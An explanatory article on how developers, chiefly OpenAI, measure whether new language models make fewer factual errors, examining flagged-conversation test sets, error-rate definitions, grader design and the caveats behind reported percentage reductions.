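# Measuring whether new language models make fewer factual errors, using conversations that users flagged

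## Error-rate claims and the terms needed to read them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state things that are false. Developers often announce that a new model makes a certain percentage fewer factual errors than the old one. Some of these percentages come from private tests, for which the developer collects real conversations where users reported a factual error and reuses them to test later models. Such a collection is a flagged-error test set.

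On 5 May 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. The company's announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), reports that the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than the old one on a set of "especially challenging" conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

- Which conversations did the developer use? Earlier models had already failed on these. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company cautioned that they are "not a representative slice of all production traffic".
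- Which old model did the new one compete against, and in what setting? Here it was GPT-5.3 Instant, and a weaker opponent would have made the cut look larger. Web search matters too: in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the cut on flagged conversations was 22.5% with web access and 9.6% without.
- Who decided what was an error? OpenAI used another language model, which could look things up on the web.
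- Which rate fell? "Inaccurate claims" could mean the number of false statements or their share of all statements. OpenAI also described the new model's answers as tighter, and a model that writes less will make fewer false statements even if it is no more accurate. The system card reports shares, which suggests that the 37.3% is a fall in a share.
- How many cases were there? OpenAI gave no number in the announcement. A cut measured on 60 conversations deserves much less trust than one measured on 6,000.

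### Claims, responses and rates

A factual error is a checkable statement in an answer that is false. Suppose a user asks about Kilimanjaro, and a model replies that it is in Kenya and is the finest sight in Africa. "In Kenya" is a factual error because the mountain is in Tanzania. "The finest sight in Africa" is an opinion, so it can't be checked. Developers usually call a factual error a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the term for "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

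A claim is a single checkable statement, and a response is everything the model writes in reply to one message. The Kilimanjaro response contains three claims (the volcano, the country and the height), one of which is false. The claim-level error rate is the share of claims, across all responses, that the grader judges false. The response-level error rate is the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. For the Kilimanjaro response alone, the claim-level rate is 33% and the response-level rate is 100%.

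These two rates can change by different amounts. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, while its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors. An answer that improves from three false claims to one still counts as an answer with an error. The two rates can also count errors of different severity. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the claim-level rate covers minor and major errors, but the response-level rate covers only major ones.

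Even counting claims takes judgment, as an example in the GPT-5.5 Instant announcement shows. A user asked for a check of some algebra. GPT-5.5 Instant first called the work correct, then tried the solution in the original equation, found that it failed, identified the user's mistake and gave the right answer. GPT-5.3 Instant, given the same algebra, also found that the solution failed but wrongly concluded that the equation had no real solution. OpenAI rightly presented the newer model's answer as the better one. But a strict grader would find a false claim in its opening line, and both answers would count equally as containing an error in the response-level rate.

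The grader is the person or model that decides which statements in an answer are false, for instance someone who looks up Kilimanjaro and marks "in Kenya" wrong. For the GPT-5 tests, OpenAI had humans independently assess claims that its AI grader had extracted, and the humans and the grader agreed on whether a claim was factual 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. This is somewhat reassuring, though the conclusion comes from the company that built the grader.

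Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know: "I'm not sure which country Kilimanjaro is in." A model can cut its errors sharply just by abstaining more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
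| Wrong | 75% | 26% |

The newer model made 65% fewer errors and gave slightly fewer right answers. OpenAI argues that a wrong answer is worse than an abstention, which is surely true for a user who would have believed the wrong answer. But someone who heard only "65% fewer errors" would not guess that the newer model attempted about half as many questions.

Production traffic is the conversations people have with a deployed model, such as the questions they type into ChatGPT. It excludes questions that researchers write for a test.

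A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests, published at release. The card for GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, has a section on hallucinations that describes the prompts and the grader. When a test is private, the card is often an outsider's only source on how the developer ran it, and some cards explain more than others. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how the company performed its evaluations (Fortune, 2026).

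### Relative and absolute reductions

A relative reduction is the fall in an error rate as a share of the old rate. An absolute reduction is the same fall measured in percentage points. If a model's error rate drops from 10% to 5%, the relative reduction is 50% and the absolute reduction is 5 percentage points.

Announcements tend to give the relative figure, which is usually the larger number. OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, had a claim-level error rate 26% lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the rates as 12.9% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for gpt-5-main. The absolute reduction is 3.3 points, or about three fewer false claims in every hundred. Both figures are accurate, but readers can't calculate the absolute reduction from the relative one alone. A 37.3% cut, for example,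 removes about 11 false claims per hundred if the old rate was 30%, but about one if it was 3%.

Readers also need to know whether the percentage describes errors or right answers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests. OpenAI's launch post described GPT-4's score on those tests as 40% higher. If 19 points is 40% of the old score, the old score was about 47.5% and the new one about 66.5%. The share of wrong answers therefore fell from about 52.5% to 33.5%, a relative reduction of 36%. The same result can be reported as a 19-point gain, a 40% higher score or 36% fewer wrong answers.

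### Early claims

Claims of this kind are older than ChatGPT. In March 2022 OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that its InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text. The 19-point claim for GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It came from "adversarially-designed" tests, meaning that OpenAI wrote them to provoke mistakes. A week later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found GPT-4 more likely than GPT-3.5 to spread misinformation when a tester prompted it to, according to Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023). The two findings are compatible, since a model can get more questions right and also be more willing to write a falsehood on request. That November *Introducing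 Claude 2.1* (2023), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, announced a "2x decrease in false statements" compared with Claude 2.0. Anthropic used a large set of complex factual questions that probed known weaknesses in current models, and it counted wrong claims separately from admissions of uncertainty. Claude 2.1 was significantly more likely to admit uncertainty than to give incorrect information, so at least part of the halving probably came from abstention. Anthropic did not publish the two rates or the number of questions.

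### Four kinds of factuality test

The simplest tests use short questions with known answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a set of 4,326 such questions. Hired trainers wrote questions that each had one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and OpenAI kept a question only if a second trainer independently reached the same answer. The company still estimates that about 3% of the set is faulty. The grader compares the model's answer with the known one. If the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

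Short questions are good for comparing models from different companies, because OpenAI published SimpleQA and anyone can run it cheaply. They test a narrow skill, though, and OpenAI left open whether a model that does well on them also writes accurate long answers. They also get easier as models improve. GPT-4o scored below 40% on SimpleQA in 2024. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% correctly on SimpleQA Verified, which Google derived from SimpleQA.

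To estimate how often people actually encounter errors, developers instead use prompts representative of ordinary use. The GPT-5 rates above come from a test of this kind. A developer can stay very close to real use by taking recent conversations and replacing only the last answer. OpenAI did this to measure disallowed content, not factual errors, in GPT-5.5, using de-identified conversations with the previous model. Much ordinary use, such as asking for a friendlier version of an email, involves few facts and so gives a model few chances to make factual errors. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI therefore drew its main prompt set from "factuality-heavy" conversations. This produces more errors to study, but the resulting error rate no longer estimates what an average user sees.

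High-stakes prompts cover subjects where a false answer can do serious harm. OpenAI's set consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A general test counts a wrong drug dose and a wrong film release date as one false claim each, so a model could score better by improving on films but not on drugs. Testing high-stakes prompts separately shows whether the model improved on them.

Flagged errors are used to test whether a new model does better in conversations where older models are known to have failed a user. The idea goes back at least to GPT-4. For one test, OpenAI gathered real examples that had been flagged as "not being factual", checked them, and created a factual version where it could. It then assessed the model's output against that version. OpenAI did not say who had flagged the examples, but by 2026 it was describing the source as ChatGPT's users. The practice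 continues in the October card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which has a section headed "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users".

### Why developers want flagged errors

One advantage of flagged conversations is that the questions come from real users. SimpleQA uses questions written to have a single fixed answer, whereas real users ask about several things at once, leave out context, and ask follow-up questions that depend on what the model wrote earlier. A flag is also some evidence that the mistake mattered, because a user noticed it and took the trouble to report it. OpenAI says it uses this test to focus on cases where factual problems have harmed the user experience.

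Flagged conversations are also useful because they are difficult, which matters more as models improve. Suppose that on easy prompts, 2% of an old model's claims are false, compared with 1% of a new model's. In 1,000 claims from each, a grader would expect to find about 20 errors and 10 errors, a gap that could be due to chance. On prompts hard enough to raise the rates to 20% and 10%, the grader would expect about 200 errors and 100. The relative reduction is 50% in both cases, but it is easy to distinguish from chance only on the harder prompts. OpenAI similarly says it designed all three of its prompt sets for GPT-5.5 Instant to be difficult so that they would provide "a sensitive research signal over time".

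## Building a test from conversations that users flagged

A developer builds the test by collecting users' reports, confirming that each flagged statement was false and removing personal details. The developer then cuts each conversation just before the faulty answer, so that a new model can write its own. The next steps are to remove duplicates, sort the conversations by subject, and record when each error happened and which model made it. The developer then keeps the set fixed, so that later models can be tested on the same conversations.

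OpenAI has published only a short description of its finished set. The table combines information from the GPT-5.5 Instant card and three later OpenAI cards: *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Step | What the cards disclose |
|---|---|
| Collect reports | Users of "prior models" flagged the conversations as containing factual errors, by an unstated route |
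| Confirm the error | Nothing (for GPT-4, in 2023, OpenAI said that it had checked flagged examples) |
| Remove personal details | The conversations are "de-identified", by an unstated method |
| Cut the conversation | New models write fresh responses, but the cards don't give the cutting point |
| Remove duplicates | Nothing |
| Sort by subject | Nothing |
| Record date and model | "Prior models", without names or dates |
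| Freeze the set | Nothing |

The rest has to come from general practice and from researchers who have worked with user feedback in the open.

### Collecting reports

The simplest source of flagged conversations is the thumbs-down button, but few people press it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an AI coding assistant over nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked at 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant and found 65 dislikes, roughly one per 600 sessions.

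Users also give a thumbs-down for reasons other than factual errors. Hong and colleagues built a test set from negative feedback and sorted the failures in it by type. The most common failure was that the answer was too long. A developer who treated every thumbs-down as a report of a factual error would mostly be testing for other problems.

Written complaints give more detail than a thumbs-down, though often not much more. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what keeps users from giving good feedback, tended to write comments like "Improve the flow", and some said they struggled to put the problem into words. A form that asks users to mark the false sentence should produce more precise reports, but fewer people will fill it in. OpenAI's phrase "specifically flagged as containing factual errors" suggests a more precise report than a thumbs-down, but it would also fit a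 system in which a language model picks out users' comments about facts.

Many users correct the model in their next message, for example with "No, Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania." A language model can search old conversations for such replies. With this approach, Nam and colleagues found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns, more than ten times the share that carried a button rating. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) sorted negative replies into four types: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out a mistake and corrects it, points out a mistake without correcting it, or asks for clarification. Replies that include a correction are the most useful for a factual test because they supply a possible right answer.

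Automatic searches also introduce noise. The Google team's first search often misclassified pasted error messages as annoyance, so the researchers added a step to separate what the user had typed from computer output. In the Chinese sample, repeated questions were by far the most common signal, with 10,337 cases compared with 199 outright complaints. People repeat questions after slow or unhelpful answers as well as false ones.

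### Which errors users flag

Users can only report errors that they recognise. Someone who has climbed Kilimanjaro will notice if a chatbot wrongly places it in Kenya, while a pupil doing homework may copy the error down. People researching a subject outside their expertise find it harder to verify what ChatGPT tells them, according to a National Law Review commentary on the GPT-4 system card. Errors with quick consequences are also more likely to be noticed. Code that calls a nonexistent function fails within seconds, but a slightly wrong tax rule may go unnoticed for a year, and by then the user may not connect it with the chatbot.

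A small difference in how often people notice errors can dominate a test set. Suppose a model makes 1,000 obvious errors and 1,000 subtle ones, and users flag 5% of the obvious errors and 0.5% of the subtle ones:

| | Errors made | Share flagged | Errors in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Subtle | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

Obvious errors are half of all errors in ordinary use and 91% of those in the test set. If a new model makes only half of the obvious errors but all of the subtle ones, its errors in ordinary use fall from 2,000 to 1,500, a reduction of 25%. In the test set they fall from 55 to 30, a reduction of 45%.

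If the developer knew both flagging rates, it could correct for them by counting each subtle error ten times. But the correction would depend on only five conversations, which is far too few. Learning the flagging rate for subtle errors also requires first finding those errors some other way, such as by paying experts to check a random sample of answers.

The people who report errors are also probably not typical users. One participant in *Feedback by Design* hardly gave AI systems any feedback. Others stopped once the assistant had got basic things wrong more than twice, or gave up on the whole task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. Some of the worst conversations therefore probably go unflagged. The most disappointed users may also stop using the product. Nam and colleagues found that people whose early messages were more negative were less likely to return over the next four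 weeks, although the correlation was weak (0.15).

Long conversations are probably also overrepresented in a flagged set. In the Google data, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that negative feedback was frequent in users' later turns in two public collections of chatbot conversations. This is partly because a bad answer prolongs a conversation. But someone who asks one question, gets a false answer and leaves satisfied will not appear in the set. There is much less evidence on how people who flag errors differ from other users in age, profession or expertise.

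### Confirming that the user was right

Sometimes the user is wrong. Nam and colleagues point out that a person may be frustrated by a correct answer that they don't understand, and satisfied with one that is subtly incorrect. The first case produces a false flag. For example, a user who believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon might flag the correct answer that it is not.

False flags most distort the reproduction rate, the share of test conversations in which a model repeats the specific error that the user flagged. OpenAI reports on this for GPT-5.6, so its set must include some record of what each user objected to. Suppose a set has 1,000 conversations and the user was wrong in 100 of them. A model that repeats 90 of the 900 real errors has a true reproduction rate of 10%. If it also repeats the 100 correct statements, as it should, its measured rate is 19%. A later model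 that repeats 45 of the real errors and all the correct statements would have a measured rate of 14.5%, so a true reduction of 50% would appear to be 24%. A model could also lower its measured rate by agreeing with users' misconceptions.

The response-level error rate is less vulnerable to false flags, provided that the grader checks each answer without assuming that the user was right. A false flag then adds a conversation that may be easier than the rest, but the grader still counts a correct answer as correct.

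Other complaints have nothing to do with truth. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. The recipe was not wrong, since the user had not mentioned the requirement. The researchers used a language model to select the complaints that would apply to everyone who asked the same question, which left only 47.9%. A human reviewer checked a sample of 165 of the model's decisions and agreed with 86.1% of them. Many of the remaining complaints would still concern something other than a fact.

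The developer must then choose who confirms the flags. An experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues gives some reason for caution about using a language model, even though specialists are slow and expensive and a developer may have tens of thousands of reports to check. The researchers planted errors in good answers, for instance by swapping the name of one software library for another. A model then revised each answer twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. The researchers kept the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. This judge chose the repaired answer only 54.6% of the time when the larger of the two models they tried had made the revisions, and 80.9% of the time when the smaller one had.

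The lower figure comes from errors that a fairly capable model could not fix without help. User reports are most valuable for these errors, but a model used to check flags may discard many of them, which would skew the set even further towards obvious errors. However, the experiment did not test fact-checking directly, because the judge compared whole answers. A checker that looks up one disputed statement on the web should do better.

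A developer can help the checker by showing it the user's complaint. In the same experiment, complaints raised the larger model's repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the smaller model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. The checker may accept complaints too readily, so it should have to find its own evidence, and a person should review a sample of both the accepted and the rejected flags. Surprising scores are also worth investigating. In a separate test for disallowed content, OpenAI traced one such score to requests to translate objectionable text, and found that these requests did not break its rules.

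### Removing personal details

People tell chatbots about their health, debts and divorces, so a developer has to remove identifying details before its staff reuse a conversation. Hong and colleagues used conversations only from users who had joined a voluntary programme. They removed personal details with fixed rules and a language model that ran on their own machines, so they didn't have to send private text to another company.

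Removing too many personal details from a conversation can ruin the test. Suppose a 67-year-old woman from Leeds asks whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, and the model wrongly tells her that it is safe. The developer can remove "Leeds" without affecting the test. But removing "warfarin" changes the question, and the original answer may no longer be false. Deleting only names is often not enough to protect the user, because a rare illness, a job and a small town can together identify one person.

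Developers probably keep these sets private in large part to protect users' privacy. Hong and colleagues did release theirs, with users' consent and on the condition that others use it only for evaluation. But requiring consent limits the set to people willing to give it. For a different test, which replays recent ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used only those from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. If the same rule applies to the flagged set, it excludes people who opted out, and they may well be the ones who discuss the most sensitive subjects. Another reason to keep a set private is that published questions can end up in the training data of later models.

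### Cutting the conversation

The new model should get the same input the old model had just before it made the mistake, so the developer keeps the conversation up to the user's question and deletes the faulty answer and everything after it. Hong and colleagues did this for 4,900 conversations and had each model write a new reply to the latest question.

Finding the right place to cut is hard because users often notice an error late. Suppose a user asks for a good mountain to climb in Africa, and the model recommends Kilimanjaro, "in Kenya". The user asks about visas, the model describes Kenya's visa rules, and only then does the user object. If the developer cuts just before the visa answer, the conversation given to the new model will already say that Kilimanjaro is in Kenya. The test will then measure whether the new model corrects an earlier mistake, which is worth knowing but different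 from whether it would have made the mistake itself.

Leaving the user's complaint in the conversation changes the test even more. Hong and colleagues left it in for a separate set of 500 conversations, to see whether models could satisfy a user who was already annoyed. The best model gave a satisfactory reply in only 12.8% of these conversations.

The old model may also have received more than the text of the conversation, such as an uploaded photo, a page of search results or stored notes about the user. If the new model doesn't get the same material, the comparison is unfair. When OpenAI replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it left out those that involved more than text. It also found coding agents hard to replay, because they change files and other systems as they work, and it had to simulate their tools. It is unclear how OpenAI handles these problems in the flagged set. OpenAI calls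 the material "prompts" in its GPT-5.4 announcement but "conversations" in its system cards, so an outsider can't be sure how much of the earlier exchange a new model receives.

### Duplicates and subjects

One common mistake can make up a large share of a test set. Suppose 200 of 1,000 flagged conversations contain the same wrong election date. A new model that gets the date right will make a fifth fewer errors because of that one correction. If the developer keeps only one of the 200 conversations, 801 remain, and the correction removes only one error. But 200 people did run into the mistake, so a developer that wants to measure harm to users could reasonably give that conversation extra weight. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the developer made.

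Software that compares wording will miss many duplicates. "When was the election?" and "How many days until I vote?" share almost no words, but a model can get both wrong because of the same false date. Comparing the false statements works better. Capping the number of conversations from each user also helps, because otherwise a few people who flag often can determine much of the result.

Sorting the conversations by subject shows where a model has improved. It also lets the developer compare the set with production traffic. If programming makes up 40% of the flags but 10% of conversations, it will count four times as much in the overall result as it does in production. But dividing the set into narrow subjects can leave too few cases in each. Hong and colleagues used 83 subject areas for 7,400 test cases, an average of about 89 each. A set of 1,000 conversations divided the same way would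 have about 12 in each area, too few to support a conclusion about any of them.

### Dates and answers that go out of date

An answer stored as correct can become false over time. In the GPT-5.3 Instant announcement, OpenAI shows two models' replies to a question about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball off-season. The older model named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which was from the previous off-season, and the newer one named Kyle Tucker's with the Los Angeles Dodgers. The older model's answer was wrong because the question specified the season. But suppose a user had asked about "this off-season" in January 2025 and flagged a wrong name, and the developer had stored "Soto" as the right answer. A year later, a model that searched the web and answered "Tucker" would fail the test, while a model with outdated knowledge would pass.

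A statement that was false when the model made it can also become true later. For example, a model might wrongly state in May that a minister has resigned, and a user might flag the error. If the minister then resigns in June, a grader with web access may well mark the statement as true in July.

One way to avoid grading against outdated answers is to drop every question whose answer can change, as OpenAI did when it built SimpleQA. In a flagged set, this would remove news, prices, sport and much of the law, where people often get outdated answers. Another way is to give both the model and the grader the date of the original conversation and ask them to answer as of that day. This works less well if either can search the web, since most of what they find will be current. It is safest to recheck the stored answers before each use and remove any that have changed. All three methods require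 a date on every conversation.

The developer should also record which model made each error. A test set drawn entirely from one model's mistakes puts that model at a disadvantage against its successor, and the size of that disadvantage can't be measured without the record.

### Freezing the set

Once the test set is ready, the developer stops changing it and keeps it separate from the data used to train models. Taking the test and training data from different periods makes this easier. Hong and colleagues took their test conversations from January to March 2026 and trained their automatic judge on feedback from May, so that the test cases could not be in the judge's training data.

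A fixed set of flagged conversations gives the cleanest comparison over time, but its questions gradually become dated, and more of them test for errors that current models no longer make. Adding recently flagged conversations keeps the set relevant, but the developer then has to rerun the older models on the new version. Otherwise, a change in the questions will look like a change in the models. OpenAI warns that the datasets and graders for its disallowed content tests change over time, and that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable. If the flagged set changes too, the percentage reductions in errors from successive announcements can't be reliably combined into one long-run figure.

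### OpenAI's warnings about the set

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI repeats its caution from the GPT-5.5 Instant card that the flagged conversations do not represent production traffic. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it expects error rates on the set to be "much higher than the true error rates in production". In the August card, it gives a similar warning about its factuality-heavy and high-stakes prompts.

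The warning is necessary because every properly confirmed conversation in the set contains an error by the model that wrote it. That model's response-level error rate on those original answers is therefore 100%, whether it makes an error in one of every five answers in ordinary use or one of every 5,000.

Hong and colleagues give a rough idea of how much harder flagged conversations are for new models. On three public sets of English prompts, the models they tested gave satisfactory answers an average of 84.1%, 81.8% and 69.1% of the time. On conversations that had drawn negative feedback, the average was 45.9%. The comparison is imperfect because those conversations were mostly in Chinese and the scores measure predicted user satisfaction, not accuracy.

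Estimating how often a model makes errors in ordinary use requires a sample of ordinary conversations rather than flagged ones. OpenAI replays ordinary conversations to measure disallowed content. From a random sample of them, it estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that family, would break OpenAI's harassment policy.

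## Running two model versions and grading their answers

After freezing the test set, the developer runs the old and new models on the same conversations, and a grader checks both sets of answers. Differences between the runs other than the model can also change the error rates, so the developer has to keep all other conditions the same.

### Matching the conditions

A model that can search the web doesn't have to rely on memory, so comparing a new model that can search with an old one that can't would mostly measure the value of searching. OpenAI tested GPT-5 both with and without browsing. ChatGPT browses by default, but many developers who build on the model don't use browsing, so the two results apply to different users. For the tests without browsing, OpenAI told the grader to ignore statements about what information the web contains, because the model couldn't check them.

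Reasoning effort is how much a model works through a problem before it answers. In August 2026, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest settings in use, to capture "the vast majority of usage". It ran its capability tests at the highest setting, to find the limit of what the models could do.

The choice of setting affects the size of the reported improvement. On flagged conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol were especially large at very low settings. Results from those settings are a fair guide for most ChatGPT users, but someone who always uses the highest setting can expect a smaller gain. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, instead gives each model's best score across all settings.

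*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had its score on a hacking test raised from 5.5% to 11.5% between two versions of an OpenAI announcement. OpenAI explained that the higher score came from a reasoning level it doesn't sell, and later restored the lower score.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. If only the new model's prompt included "say so when you are unsure", that instruction would probably reduce its errors. On a coding test called FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions, including one to avoid unrelated clean-up, and doesn't mention giving them to the other models. It says it did not optimise these instructions for the test. OpenAI also warns that it ran its models in a research environment or through its developer interface, where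 the system prompt and tools can differ from those in ChatGPT.

Two models with the same name can differ too. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. The GPT-6 Astra announcement compares Astra with the version of Sol in Codex, Work and the developer interface, which differed slightly from the one people used in ordinary ChatGPT chats.

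When OpenAI reruns an older model, it normally uses the latest version. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate at launch, updates bring this down to 8%, and its successor's rate is 6%. The successor's error rate is 40% lower than the launch version's but 25% lower than the latest version's. The latest version is the better comparison for users who are about to be switched to the new model, but the developer should say which version it used. In the August card, OpenAI names the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant as the baseline for disallowed content, but in the section on hallucinations it writes only "GPT-5.5 Instant".

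The developer should also run both models at about the same time, because facts and search results change. Otherwise the new model may find a correction that nobody had published when the old model searched.

Finally, models can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gets a question wrong in 30% of attempts, a single answer will give an error rate of either 0% or 100% on that question, while ten answers will usually give a rate near 30%. It is therefore better to take several answers per prompt, and the same number from each model. But extra answers can't make up for too few prompts. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warned that its confidence intervals on capability tests with very few problems could be too narrow, because they reflected variation between attempts at the same problem but not all the variation between problems.

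### When a developer's own run goes wrong

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, a public test of answers to clinicians' questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 60.5. On 22 September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores in the system card "to correct for a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". The new score is 64.7, which widens GPT-6 Astra's lead from 2.9 points to 4.2. OpenAI did not explain what it had misconfigured.

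This mistake had made the new model look worse. A mistake that makes a new model look better is just as possible, but a developer is less likely to look for it, because people investigate disappointing scores more readily than flattering ones. Outside researchers can rerun HealthBench, but only OpenAI can rerun the flagged-error test set.

Forlini found a larger change in the announcement's "internal hallucination benchmark". The announcement first listed error rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that day it listed 2% and 9.4%, which raised the relative reduction from 66% to 79%, and OpenAI then restored the original figures. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. A few points make little difference to a score of 60%, but they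 are as large as GPT-6 Astra's entire error rate on this benchmark.

This benchmark probably measures how often a model misdescribes its own capabilities, rather than how often it makes factual errors about the world. OpenAI lists it among its alignment tests and writes elsewhere in the announcement that GPT-6 Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. That ratio matches the benchmark results, which were 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol.

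### Grading claim by claim

The usual way to grade a long answer is to split it into claims and check each one. An early method, FActScore (2023), divided biographies into statements each containing one piece of information and checked them against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) extended the approach to other subjects. It rewrote vague references such as "he" so that each claim could stand alone, and removed claims that were irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) skipped unverifiable statements and used neighbouring sentences to interpret each claim. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), VeriScore's designers argued that SAFE's relevance check discarded too many checkable claims.

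OpenAI's grading follows the same pattern. The most detailed public description is in the GPT-5 card, which includes the instructions OpenAI gave o3, one of its earlier models, for grading answers to public test questions. OpenAI has not published its instructions for grading ChatGPT conversations. The August 2026 card describes the grader for those conversations only as a language model with web access, so the test on flagged conversations may differ in detail.

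OpenAI told o3 to split each answer into claims, write each claim as a sentence that makes sense alone, and list repeated claims only once. In its example, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, which say that he is a politician, is an attorney, was the 44th president, served from 2009 to 2017, is a Democrat, and was the first African American president. If the answer had given the wrong dates, one claim in six (17%) would be false. A grader that combined "44th president" and the dates into one claim would find one false claim in five (20%).

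Language models usually split answers into claims accurately but not consistently. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted and found only one that misrepresented the original answer. But when Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The measured error rate can therefore change a little even when the answers stay the same.

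OpenAI told o3 to ignore fiction and concentrate on facts about the real world. It also told o3 to leave out irrelevant claims, but its definition of relevance included any claim whose subject was related to any subject in the prompt, which excludes very little. True but irrelevant claims lower the claim-level error rate. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from long answers, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and 11 to 15 for more general questions. These figures may overstate the effect, since the model that judged relevance was right about only 55% of the claims it removed.

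**Searching for evidence.** The grader received ten claims at a time and could make up to three web searches for each. The choice of sources can matter more than the choice of model. Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against web search results, then against each person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed. Many true facts about a person are not in their Wikipedia article, and VeriScore gives a true claim without evidence the same label as a false one. With web search, if a model copies a mistake from a web page and the grader finds the same page, the grader may mark the mistake as true.

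OpenAI also showed the grader the original question and the full answer, because the splitting step might have misworded a claim and OpenAI didn't want to count an error that wasn't in the answer. But seeing the full answer can make some graders too lenient. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and the passage needed to check it. When they added the question and the full answer, the share of claims that one small Japanese model marked as supported rose from 54% to 93%. The change had much less effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.

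OpenAI's grader labelled each claim true, false or unsure. Suppose that out of 100 claims, 85 are true, 5 are false and 10 are unsure. The error rate is 5% if the developer counts the unsure claims as correct, 5.6% if it leaves them out, and 15% if it counts them as errors. OpenAI does not say in the GPT-5 card which method it used.

The developer then calculates the claim-level and response-level error rates. In a flagged-error test, the grader can also compare each answer with the user's complaint to find how often the model repeats the flagged error, which is the reproduction rate. An answer can avoid the flagged error and still contain another. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tried to induce a particular false claim in each answer, then reviewed 25 answers that had been labeled as avoiding the claim but that a model grader had still marked as wrong. In 22 of them, the grader had found a different,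 real error. Of the other three, two contained the induced claim or were otherwise mislabeled, and one was unclear. OpenAI is therefore right to report the response-level rate alongside the reproduction rate.

### How accurate model graders are

Short answers are easy for models to grade because the grader mainly has to compare a name or a date with a stored answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 short responses. To grade a long answer, a model has to find the claims and the evidence itself.

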